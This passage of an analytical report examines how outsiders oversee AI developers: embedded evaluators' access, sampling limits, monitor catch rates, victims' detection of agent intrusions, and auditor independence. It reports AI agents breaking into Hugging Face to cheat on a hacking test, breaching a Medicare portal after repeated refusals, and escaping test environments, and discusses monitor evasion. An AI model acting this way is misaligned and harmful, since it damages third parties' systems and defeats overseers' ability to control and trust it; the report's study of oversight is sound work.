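The fourth engagement concerned the pace of research at Anthropic more than the conduct of agents, but it was the longest test of deep access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives its staffing and dates. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents over time. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting data for METR and commenting on its analysis.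 In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

METR wrote that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks to faster progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. An evaluator with half the data could therefore have reached a different conclusion in good faith. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers outside the company can't repeat the assessment.

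### What the chief executives promised

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, which he saw as key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without making the same commitment. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for independent assessment but, as companies have described it, includes less about access.

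"Employee-like" access could mean many things, since no employee sees everything and a security engineer's access is very different from a salesperson's. Charnock and colleagues more usefully compare the evaluator to an employee who conducts similar risk assessments or to a senior alignment researcher.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to that. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. According to CNA, the team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the technical design of the models). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging employees to share information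 with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

METR is the only evaluator with this access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier adds employee-like access.

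Tiered access lets a company try out an evaluator before giving it more access, and Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's access after the current review. Tiers could also let a company advertise a long list of evaluators when only one can see much. In October, Anthropic's work with Faculty (Accenture's AI business) and its talks with Hugging Face were at an early stage.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. It signed agreements with four organisations, each of which has a separate task:

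| Assessor | Task | Access and time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and approved staff; six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts and monitoring records from that run |
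| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results, safety documents and researchers; six weeks |
| Goodfire | How models work internally, in order to monitor and correct training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, with few details |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence against the third claim could be scattered across the company's internal activity, where no test of a released model would find it. METR may set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how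 test results affect release decisions.

But access to selected material for a particular study is much narrower than an employee's access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", weaker wording than Altman's. Von Arx complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI's description mentions discussions with researchers for both Transluce and Apollo, so the difference may be in how freely assessors can choose whom to speak to.

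Cross-checking makes embedded work valuable, but Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding. However, if an employee describes a problem that left no written trace, Apollo may be able to report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

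According to the newsletter thezvi, a more basic omission is that none of the four studies directly checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the purpose Amodei gave for embedded evaluators. A second METR study at OpenAI, on monitoring, would come closest, but the two organizations have agreed to it only provisionally and have not settled its scope. OpenAI acknowledges that even METR's study of the training run is narrower than METR proposed.

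Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently dismissed, said he had watched outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why the assessors had to negotiate after Altman's public promise. He may have a grievance over his dismissal, but the published terms support his view that access falls short of the promise.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance. The company has described the agreements as a first phase, and starting small is sensible for work that few people have done before. But Altman had pledged employee-like access, and OpenAI had not provided it by late November.

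### Why companies limit access

The companies' main argument is that an evaluator might take trade secrets, such as a training method, to a rival. This could happen unintentionally, because people in an office overhear conversations and see things outside the scope of their work. Some of that knowledge is hard to protect with a confidentiality agreement, because an evaluator who has learned how a company's engineers approach a problem can't forget it on joining a competitor.

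Giving more people access to powerful models also gives attackers more accounts to steal, and some safety information would help people who want to misuse a model. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave another reason to withhold information when he defended the redactions in METR's report on research speed. He said that revealing the causes of the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

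Most of these concerns can be met without hiding the material from evaluators. Companies can keep devices on the premises, log what evaluators open, screen what they take away, and require them to wait before joining a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator under such restrictions could pose less risk to trade secrets than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival. McCandlish's argument is a reason to restrict publication, but it does not justify withholding the same information from a vetted evaluator inside the building.

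Model architecture is a harder case because it is both commercially valuable and relevant to safety. Monitors often depend on reading a model's written reasoning, and a new architecture could give the model more control over what it writes there. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators measure how changes in architecture affect monitoring. METR's team at Anthropic can compare how two models behave, but it may not know which design change caused a difference, or that a change is coming. A narrow exception to secrecy for changes that affect monitoring would give evaluators the information they need while protecting most of the design.

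### Whether so few people can cover so much

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Employee-level access also gives evaluators a large amount of material to read. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up and to leave some of it unread.

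If the job is to read what agents have done, the arithmetic supports him. Suppose that six evaluators each read 100 transcripts a day for 80 working days, at a company with 300 million transcripts. They would read 48,000, so their coverage, the share of relevant activity that they examine, would be 0.016%. If *r* is the share of transcripts that contain a particular problem and *n* is the number that the evaluators read at random, their chance of seeing at least one example is:

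P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a problem occurs in one transcript out of 10,000, the chance of finding at least one example is about 99%. If it occurs in one out of 10 million, the chance is about 0.5%, even though the company would have around 30 such transcripts. This generously assumes that evaluators recognise every problem they read. A small team can therefore find common misconduct by reading a very small share of transcripts, but it will almost certainly miss something as rare as the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found in a review of billions of runs.

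Small teams do much better when they test the safeguards. If a monitor doesn't cover a whole category of traffic, one well-chosen test can reveal the gap, however many transcripts the category contains. This is how one person could produce useful findings at Anthropic in three weeks.

Evaluators can also check a company's claims about its monitors by staging examples of misconduct and counting how many the monitor catches. Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80%. If the true rate were 80%, a test with 100 staged examples would usually give a figure between 72% and 88%, regardless of how many agents the company runs. Realistic examples are hard to make, though. Real agents may hide their conduct in ways the evaluators haven't thought of, and a monitor that catches 80% of the staged cases could catch far fewer of those.

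Investigating incidents remains slow because people have to work out what happened in each one and why. METR and Redwood spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called that attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". At the same pace, a three-person team would need 480 days on site to investigate all 80. Most are presumably smaller, but evaluators would still have to choose which to investigate, and they need the company's full list of incidents to choose well.

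AI tools can help evaluators search large collections of records, but the Hugging Face investigation shows that people must check the results. Evaluators could read a random sample of both the records the tools flagged and the ones they dismissed. This takes time, but far less than reading every record.

More money will help only if there are qualified people to hire. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, so funding is probably not its main constraint. Charnock and colleagues warn that few organisations can do this work and that embedded assessments may draw staff away from testing models before release. METR already does both kinds of work. Between late September and early November 2026, it published a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, two reviews of Anthropic's risk report, the OpenAI monitoring review and the study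 of research speed at Anthropic. It was also placing six people at Anthropic and preparing its next study at OpenAI.

Relying so heavily on METR risks more than overwork, because if its methods systematically miss some kind of misconduct, they may miss it at both companies. Apollo and Transluce use different methods at OpenAI, but they also have different tasks, so they won't necessarily catch what METR misses. Another team would have to examine some of the same systems independently to find out how much METR misses.

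## What people affected by an agent's actions can see

People can examine what an agent did to their systems, money or work without asking permission, whereas an embedded evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show. Most affected people are not third-party observers in the strict sense, because they have a stake in what they report.

### Visible effects and hidden causes

People usually notice an effect long before they learn its cause. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A customer could have known exactly how long the outage lasted without learning that an agent had caused it.

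Staff at a developer can have the same difficulty. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack says that agents compromised Artifactory, a system for storing software packages, causing an outage in early July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs before its agents reached Hugging Face.

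Affected people who have server logs can see more. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring connected the warning signs. Its staff then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which they say took hours instead of days. They could tell that the intruder was an autonomous agent from the thousands of small actions it took across many short-lived computing environments.

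Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that existed only inside OpenAI. Hugging Face had no reason to suspect that such a model was involved. It had considered two other explanations, both wrong: a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

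The logs did not show the motive either. A victim who sees stolen credentials can't easily distinguish an agent working for a criminal from one that has gone beyond a harmless instruction. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the explanation that Hugging Face reached after OpenAI had come forward, which Hugging Face still presented as an inference: the agent was taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and broke in to cheat.

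It also had to correct its account of the other parties involved. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a 30 July revision made clear that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test. An unknown third party had deployed one of the systems involved in the attack and labelled it CyberGym, the name of a different benchmark.

Hugging Face had better evidence than most victims will have, because its full reconstruction of the attack draws on the agent's own logs, which were recovered from a code sandbox. The reconstruction, excerpted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. A victim with only its own server logs would have seen the requests that arrived but little of what the agent did between them.

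The traces on the Medicare portal were much fainter. In the email that Information Age quotes, OpenAI said its agent had read parts of some program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created one small test file. The agent needed no account or password, so it left no suspicious login to find.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

| Incident | Date of the act | Who noticed first | When the affected party knew | When the public knew |
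|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during tests | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July, three to four months after the earliest test |
| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test | May | Unclear | Unclear | By late September, within five months |
| OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 11 September, after 84 days | 24 September, after 97 days |
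| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face | Within a week | 16 July, 7 days after the first recovered action |
| An open-source maintainer received malicious code in a UK AI Security Institute exercise | 2026 | The maintainer | On review, before accepting the code | Unclear |

The dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), which attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests. The Ukrainian outlet bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* calls the Google breach the first known case of a model leaving a controlled test and entering real systems. That is doubtful, since Anthropic's tests went back to April. Victims can't correct such claims if they don't know whose agent entered their systems.

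Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer noticed the agents' actions on their own, but Services Australia did not. This is probably partly because the agents caused different amounts of disturbance. The agents at Hugging Face stole credentials and took control of whole clusters, which security teams watch for, while the Medicare agent made a few odd requests through a public page.

Where people were looking mattered too. A maintainer decides which changes enter a shared piece of software, so reading unfamiliar code is the job. The maintainer saw the malicious code at the one point where it needed a person's approval, whereas nobody at Services Australia had to approve a request to the statistics portal.

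Human thieves tend to go after valuable data, and organisations concentrate their defences there, but an agent goes wherever its task leads. The Medicare agent was looking for statistics on medicine spending, so it attacked a portal that held no individual patient records. An organisation that guards its most sensitive systems well could easily miss an agent searching for less sensitive data.

Poor security at Services Australia may also have contributed. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) describes a national audit that rated the agency's management of such incidents "partly effective". But that was two years before the breach, and by the time the agency investigated, it had a security centre running day and night. According to bzh.life, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had met repeated refusals before it found a way round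 them. Those refusals could have been a warning, although public websites routinely refuse requests.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government would investigate why its systems had missed the breach. The government has since withheld the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying the review found "really good cybersecurity protections". Outsiders can't tell how he reconciles this with the government not knowing about the breach for 84 days.

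The table of five incidents omits any breach that neither the developer nor the victim noticed, so it can't show how often victims detect agents. Axios also reports that OpenAI's agents got into other third parties' systems around the time of the Hugging Face attack. The METR and Redwood investigation covered only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), so it could not have established what agents did to third parties at other times.

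### Connecting an effect to an agent

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's requests that shows who runs the agent. In a workable version, the developer's network equipment would add the developer's name, a random run number and a cryptographic signature to every request. A website owner could check the signature against the developer's published key, which would prevent a criminal from framing the developer. The owner could then send the run number to the developer, whose staff would look up the transcript.

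With such a label, OpenAI's name would have been in the Medicare portal's logs in June. Somebody would still have had to read the logs, but labels would make that easier by separating agents from other visitors. A website could, for example, alert its staff whenever a labelled agent keeps trying after several refusals.

Labels would have helped much less at Hugging Face. The agents there had escaped from their test environment and were sending commands through ordinary public web services, where OpenAI's equipment could not have labelled them. Nobody can therefore tell who sent a request from the lack of a label. Developers also have a reason to leave labels off, because some websites would block any agent that identified itself. Bollinger and colleagues list a fallback that needs no cooperation: recognising agents by statistical habits, such as their preferred domains and default cloud providers.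 They rate both its feasibility and its value as medium.

Affected parties also need someone to contact. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* shows how two companies can discuss the same attack without realising it. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it to ask about the effects. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff traced an intrusion into their own Artifactory system. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face credentials they had found during their investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI only then realised that its own agents were the attackers.

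The stolen credentials connected the two investigations. If Hugging Face had given OpenAI hashes of those credentials on 16 July, OpenAI could have searched its agents' records for a match without learning the credentials. A contact point is much more useful if the person answering can run that kind of search.

Developers also need contacts at the organisations their agents affect, as the neglected email to Services Australia showed. But OpenAI already had access to the top of the Australian government. Marles met Sam Altman in early September, a week before the formal notification, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A better address would not have shortened the month between OpenAI's discovery and its email, a delay OpenAI attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister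 says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying victims was at their own discretion, and said they would welcome a duty to do it (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). A legal deadline might remove that discretion. The government plans to legislate in 2027, but the recommendation it accepted asks it only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). That is a weaker commitment than some headlines suggest.

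Shared incident records would let investigators compare what different parties saw. Accounts of the Medicare breach differ on its date. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 18 June and Information Age gives 19 June, because it was still the 18th in the United States. A person can resolve that easily, but software matching thousands of log entries needs a common clock. Records also need to show corrections. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed, came out on 27 July, three days before Hugging Face revised its account of who had run what.

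If enough organisations contributed, the records could also give a rough idea of how many incidents everyone misses. Wildlife biologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals turn up in two separate surveys, and the same method works here. Let *V* be the number of incidents that victims notice, *D* the number that developers notice and *B* the number that both notice independently. If the two groups' chances of noticing an incident are unrelated, the total is roughly:

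N ≈ (V × D) / B

Suppose victims notice 20 incidents, developers notice 30, and 5 are on both lists. The estimated total is 120, and the two lists together contain 45 different incidents, which leaves about 75 that neither group noticed. Victims and developers probably both notice the most disruptive incidents, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also fails if investigators can't tell that two reports describe the same event, as happened for four days with Hugging Face.

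### The customers of an AI shopkeeper

People who deal with an agent every day can see mistakes that trigger no alert. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, ran the first phase of Project Vend in Anthropic's offices. Claude had to choose stock that employees would want, set prices and make a profit.

Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the agent started well, finding suppliers for speciality drinks and adjusting its stock to employees' tastes. By the end of the month it had lost money. It repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes for less than they cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked.

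A remote operator could have seen the loss in the accounts and the discounts in the messages, but would have found it much harder to see why customers were asking. Some might have wanted a cheap drink, some might have been testing the agent, and others might have heard from a colleague that it gave in to anyone. A person in the office could find out by talking to colleagues. The reason matters to an operator because a shop with one persistent haggler needs a different fix from a shop that everyone in the building has learned to exploit.

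Some of the odd behaviour had nothing to do with sales. Claude proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told it it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. Anyone who received such a message would know something had gone wrong, but an operator who tracked only stock and revenue would not.

For the second phase, Anthropic used better models and added another AI agent as "CEO", but these changes did not protect the shop from *Wall Street Journal* staff.

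These customers could observe the agent directly, but they also stood to gain from its mistakes. An employee who buys a metal cube below cost has direct evidence of a pricing error and a reason not to report it while colleagues still want to buy one. At Anthropic this probably did little harm, because staff knew that the shop was an experiment and that its failures were interesting. The journalists had an incentive to publicize failures, since an order for live fish makes a better story than routine sales.

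In an ordinary business, customers would have more reason to keep quiet about errors in their favor. Suppose an agent wrongly gives each of 50 customers a $20 discount every week. The operator loses $1,000 a week, but a customer who reports the error gives up $20 a week and gets nothing for it. The operator could offer a reward for each reported mistake, but if the agent were as easy to manipulate as Claude was in Project Vend, customers might coax it into mistakes in order to report them. It would be safer to pay a few people a fixed fee to shop as normal, write down what happened and return the goods, because they would gain nothing from the agent's errors or from exaggerating them.

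### Why victims report too little or too much

An organisation may stay quiet about a breach to avoid embarrassment. To disclose its breach, Hugging Face had to admit that flaws in its own data processing had let the intruder in. It did so within days, before it knew whether the attack had affected customers' data. Services Australia read OpenAI's email on 11 September, and the Australian public heard about the breach 13 days later. Officials needed some of that time to confirm and repair the flaw before drawing attention to it. But Information Age found messages in which government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

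Liability is another reason for organisations to stay silent, because announcing a breach may invite claims from their own customers. Victims may be no better than developers at passing on bad news. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* describes an audit that found critical deficiencies in how Services Australia notified people of data breaches. Ministers publicly condemned the Medicare breach, but the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Hugging Face, by contrast, went to law enforcement before it knew who the attacker was.

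A business that depends on a developer's models has further reasons not to accuse that developer. It may fear losing technical support or good terms, and it may need the developer's help to investigate. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead. A small firm that could not do this might have to ask an AI developer for help gathering evidence against the developer's own agent.

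Victims can also exaggerate. A manager who failed to repair a known flaw would rather blame an unstoppable AI than admit to neglect. A company hoping for compensation has a reason to overstate the damage, and a politician may find it convenient to blame a foreign technology firm. Albanese first expressed "extreme concern" about the Medicare breach and in November called its direct implications minor. Both statements can be true, since a breach can do little damage and still show that something worse is possible, but someone who heard only the first statement would probably have overestimated the harm.

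Victims can also make honest mistakes, as Hugging Face did about the kind of model that had attacked it. A victim's report therefore deserves more trust about what happened to its own systems than about who did it or why. It deserves still more trust if the victim releases log extracts or copies of altered files that others can check against the developer's records.

### What European law asks of organisations that use AI

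Under Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk AI systems ("deployers") will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. A deployer must keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities.

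These duties do not yet apply. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers have delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses in areas such as education and the administration of justice, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Even then, the duties will not cover many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that runs an office shop would not normally count as high-risk, and neither would one that looks up medicine statistics. The duties also apply to the organisation that uses an agent, so they would not require a bystander such as Services Australia to keep its server logs. OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the Medicare breach, by which time a website that deleted its logs after 60 days would have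 had no record of the agent's requests.

A deployer that depends on its provider has to tell that provider about a serious incident before it tells the authorities. This order makes sense when the provider can stop the harm quickly, but it also gives the provider a chance to influence the deployer's account. The authorities should therefore ask for the original logs along with the report.

### Monitoring public signals

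Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body that would look for signs of AI systems operating outside human control. It would gather and analyse publicly available information, a practice called open-source intelligence, and its national branches would share their findings. The body would be independent of AI developers and have lasting funding from outside the industry. They based the proposal on a literature review and 14 interviews with specialists in security, intelligence and AI.

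They identify 12 kinds of evidence and rate how feasible each would be to collect and how valuable it would be. These four show the range:

| Evidence | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that users publish of an AI system deceiving, manipulating or disobeying them | High | High |
| An AI system doing far more than its task requires, or using great skill for a trivial goal | High | High |
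| Network traffic to the companies that run advanced models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected external connections, or an AI system copying itself across infrastructure | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already documented hundreds of incidents from conversations that users posted online. Collecting these posts takes few resources and doesn't require a developer's permission. It can also reveal patterns that no single user could see, such as the same deception appearing in many conversations with one model.

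There would be many false alarms, but staff could manage to read them. Suppose that users publish a million transcripts a year, that 100 show serious misconduct, and that software flags 90 of those along with 1% of the rest. Staff would receive about 10,000 flagged transcripts, fewer than 1% of them serious. At ten minutes each, reading them would take around 1,700 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Proving that a transcript is genuine and complete would take longer, and might require the developer's records.

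The larger weakness is that users can publish only conversations with products they can reach, and they favour funny or shocking ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running inside OpenAI, so no user had a transcript to post. Published transcripts could also increase just because more people were using AI or because the news had made them suspicious.

The second kind of evidence, a mismatch between an agent's actions and its goal, can be recognised only by someone who knows the goal. Both attacks seem to fit it very well, since breaking into a government server is an extraordinary way to look up a statistic, but neither victim knew the agent's goal at the time. An operator or an embedded evaluator can read the agent's instructions, and so is much better placed to apply this test.

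*Signals in the Noise* is too optimistic about the network evidence. It claims that outsiders can monitor traffic to model providers without privileged access, but also that cloud companies and model vendors are the ones who can see the relevant traces. Its table rates unexpected connections as hard to detect without regulatory access. Public records of domain names and security certificates can help investigators follow up a suspicion, but they would rarely show that a particular agent had entered a particular server.

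Bollinger and colleagues accept that public information can't be used to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and they present it as a complement to closed sources. They published on 23 June, four days after the Medicare breach, and wrote that nobody had yet confirmed a real incident they could test their methods on. OpenAI already had records of the breach, but nobody had read them, and the breach produced no public signal until September.

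The body would probably be most useful as a place to match reports. OpenAI's review found that its models had touched several Australian government sites, each of which held at most part of the evidence. An independent office could compare what such sites held with one another's evidence and with developers' records, and could take reports from victims who are afraid to confront a supplier. Philanthropic money could pay for the staff, but the office would also need developers and cloud companies to share their records, either by agreement or because a law required it.

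## Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the observer

An embedded evaluator, unlike the owner of a hacked server, needs the developer's permission to observe, and will probably need it again next year. If the developer chooses the evaluator, pays it or decides whether to invite it back, lenient findings are good for the evaluator's business, even if the developer never asks for them.

Evaluators can become more lenient as a group without anyone being dishonest. Suppose an industry starts with 50 strict evaluators and 50 lenient ones, all of whom report what they believe. The strict ones report something serious in 40% of their engagements and the lenient ones in 10%. After a serious report, the host has a 50% chance of picking someone else next time, so 80% of the strict evaluators and 95% of the lenient ones keep their place in each round. After five rounds, about 16 strict and 39 lenient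 evaluators are left, so about 70% are lenient.

Evaluators who notice this pattern may start to give the host the benefit of the doubt in close cases, because they have staff to pay and can guess what a harsh report would cost them. Price adds to the pressure. An evaluator who skips part of the inspection can charge less than one who does all of it, and a host that only wants a favourable report loses nothing by choosing the cheaper one.

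### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court made environmental audits compulsory in 1996. Each plant with high pollution potential hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

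The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants could shop around, and those that reported paying for an audit paid about $480 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them.

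The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new arrangement and left the other 240 in the ordinary market.

| | Ordinary market | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed fee of about $900 |
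| Back-checks | None that the auditors expected | Unannounced, on 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from $700 to $1,050 per audit |

A back-check is a second, independent inspection of a sample of the observer's findings. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received the highest fee and the least accurate quarter received the lowest. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the ordinary market, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

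The legal limit for fine particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the ordinary market reported that 73% of plants emitted between 75% and 100% of the limit and that 7% exceeded it. The back-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

The back-check readings did not bunch just below the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if plants had controlled their emissions just enough to pass, or if officials had set the limit where most plants could narrowly meet it. Without the back-checks, the bunching would not have proved that auditors invented their numbers. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring, so some well-run plants got no credit for being clean.

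Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary market reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks showed it. The new arrangement cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%, but some false reporting continued. Of the particle readings taken by auditors under the new arrangement, 39% still fell in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two arrangements and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new one. This suggests that the main problem was the auditors' terms of work, since the same firms reported more honestly under the new ones.

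About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than plants in the ordinary market, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary market account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Water pollution fell most, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

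The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they found less than one and a half times the limit.

Each year, about 30% of the plants submitted no audit, even though the penalty could be closure. The new arrangement improved the reports that plants submitted but made no clear difference to how many plants submitted one.

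The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Pay for accuracy may have contributed, since the pollution that auditors reported under the new arrangement rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary market when it began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks may have contributed too. Auditors who had recently faced one also became more accurate at plants in the ordinary market, perhaps because they realised that somebody might check those as well.

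Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could pocket a higher fee and report as before. Without random assignment, plants could still reward auditors known for leniency and could arrange side payments more easily. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. I find this convincing, but the experiment did not test it, so someone who copies only one part has little idea how much of the benefit to expect. Two years was also too short to show whether back-checkers would eventually collude with auditors.

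### METR and Accenture under the same test

Four questions from Gujarat apply to any AI evaluator: who chose it, who pays it, whether anyone checks its work, and whether it gains from being accurate.

METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from their employees. According to Tom's Guide, it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 under an unpaid agreement. Its policy is to disclose in its reports any conflicts of interest that it can't remove.

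METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant". This is probably a minor problem, because even the model time for the Hugging Face investigation cost less than 1% of the commitments that METR raised in six months. METR could pay for publicly available models. But only the companies can give it access to their unreleased models and internal records, so a developer can stop much of METR's work by not inviting it back, even if it can't reduce METR's income.

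In November, while six METR staff were working inside Anthropic, METR published its finding that Anthropic's risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. That is some evidence of independence, though readers can't know what METR might have published if it hadn't needed further access.

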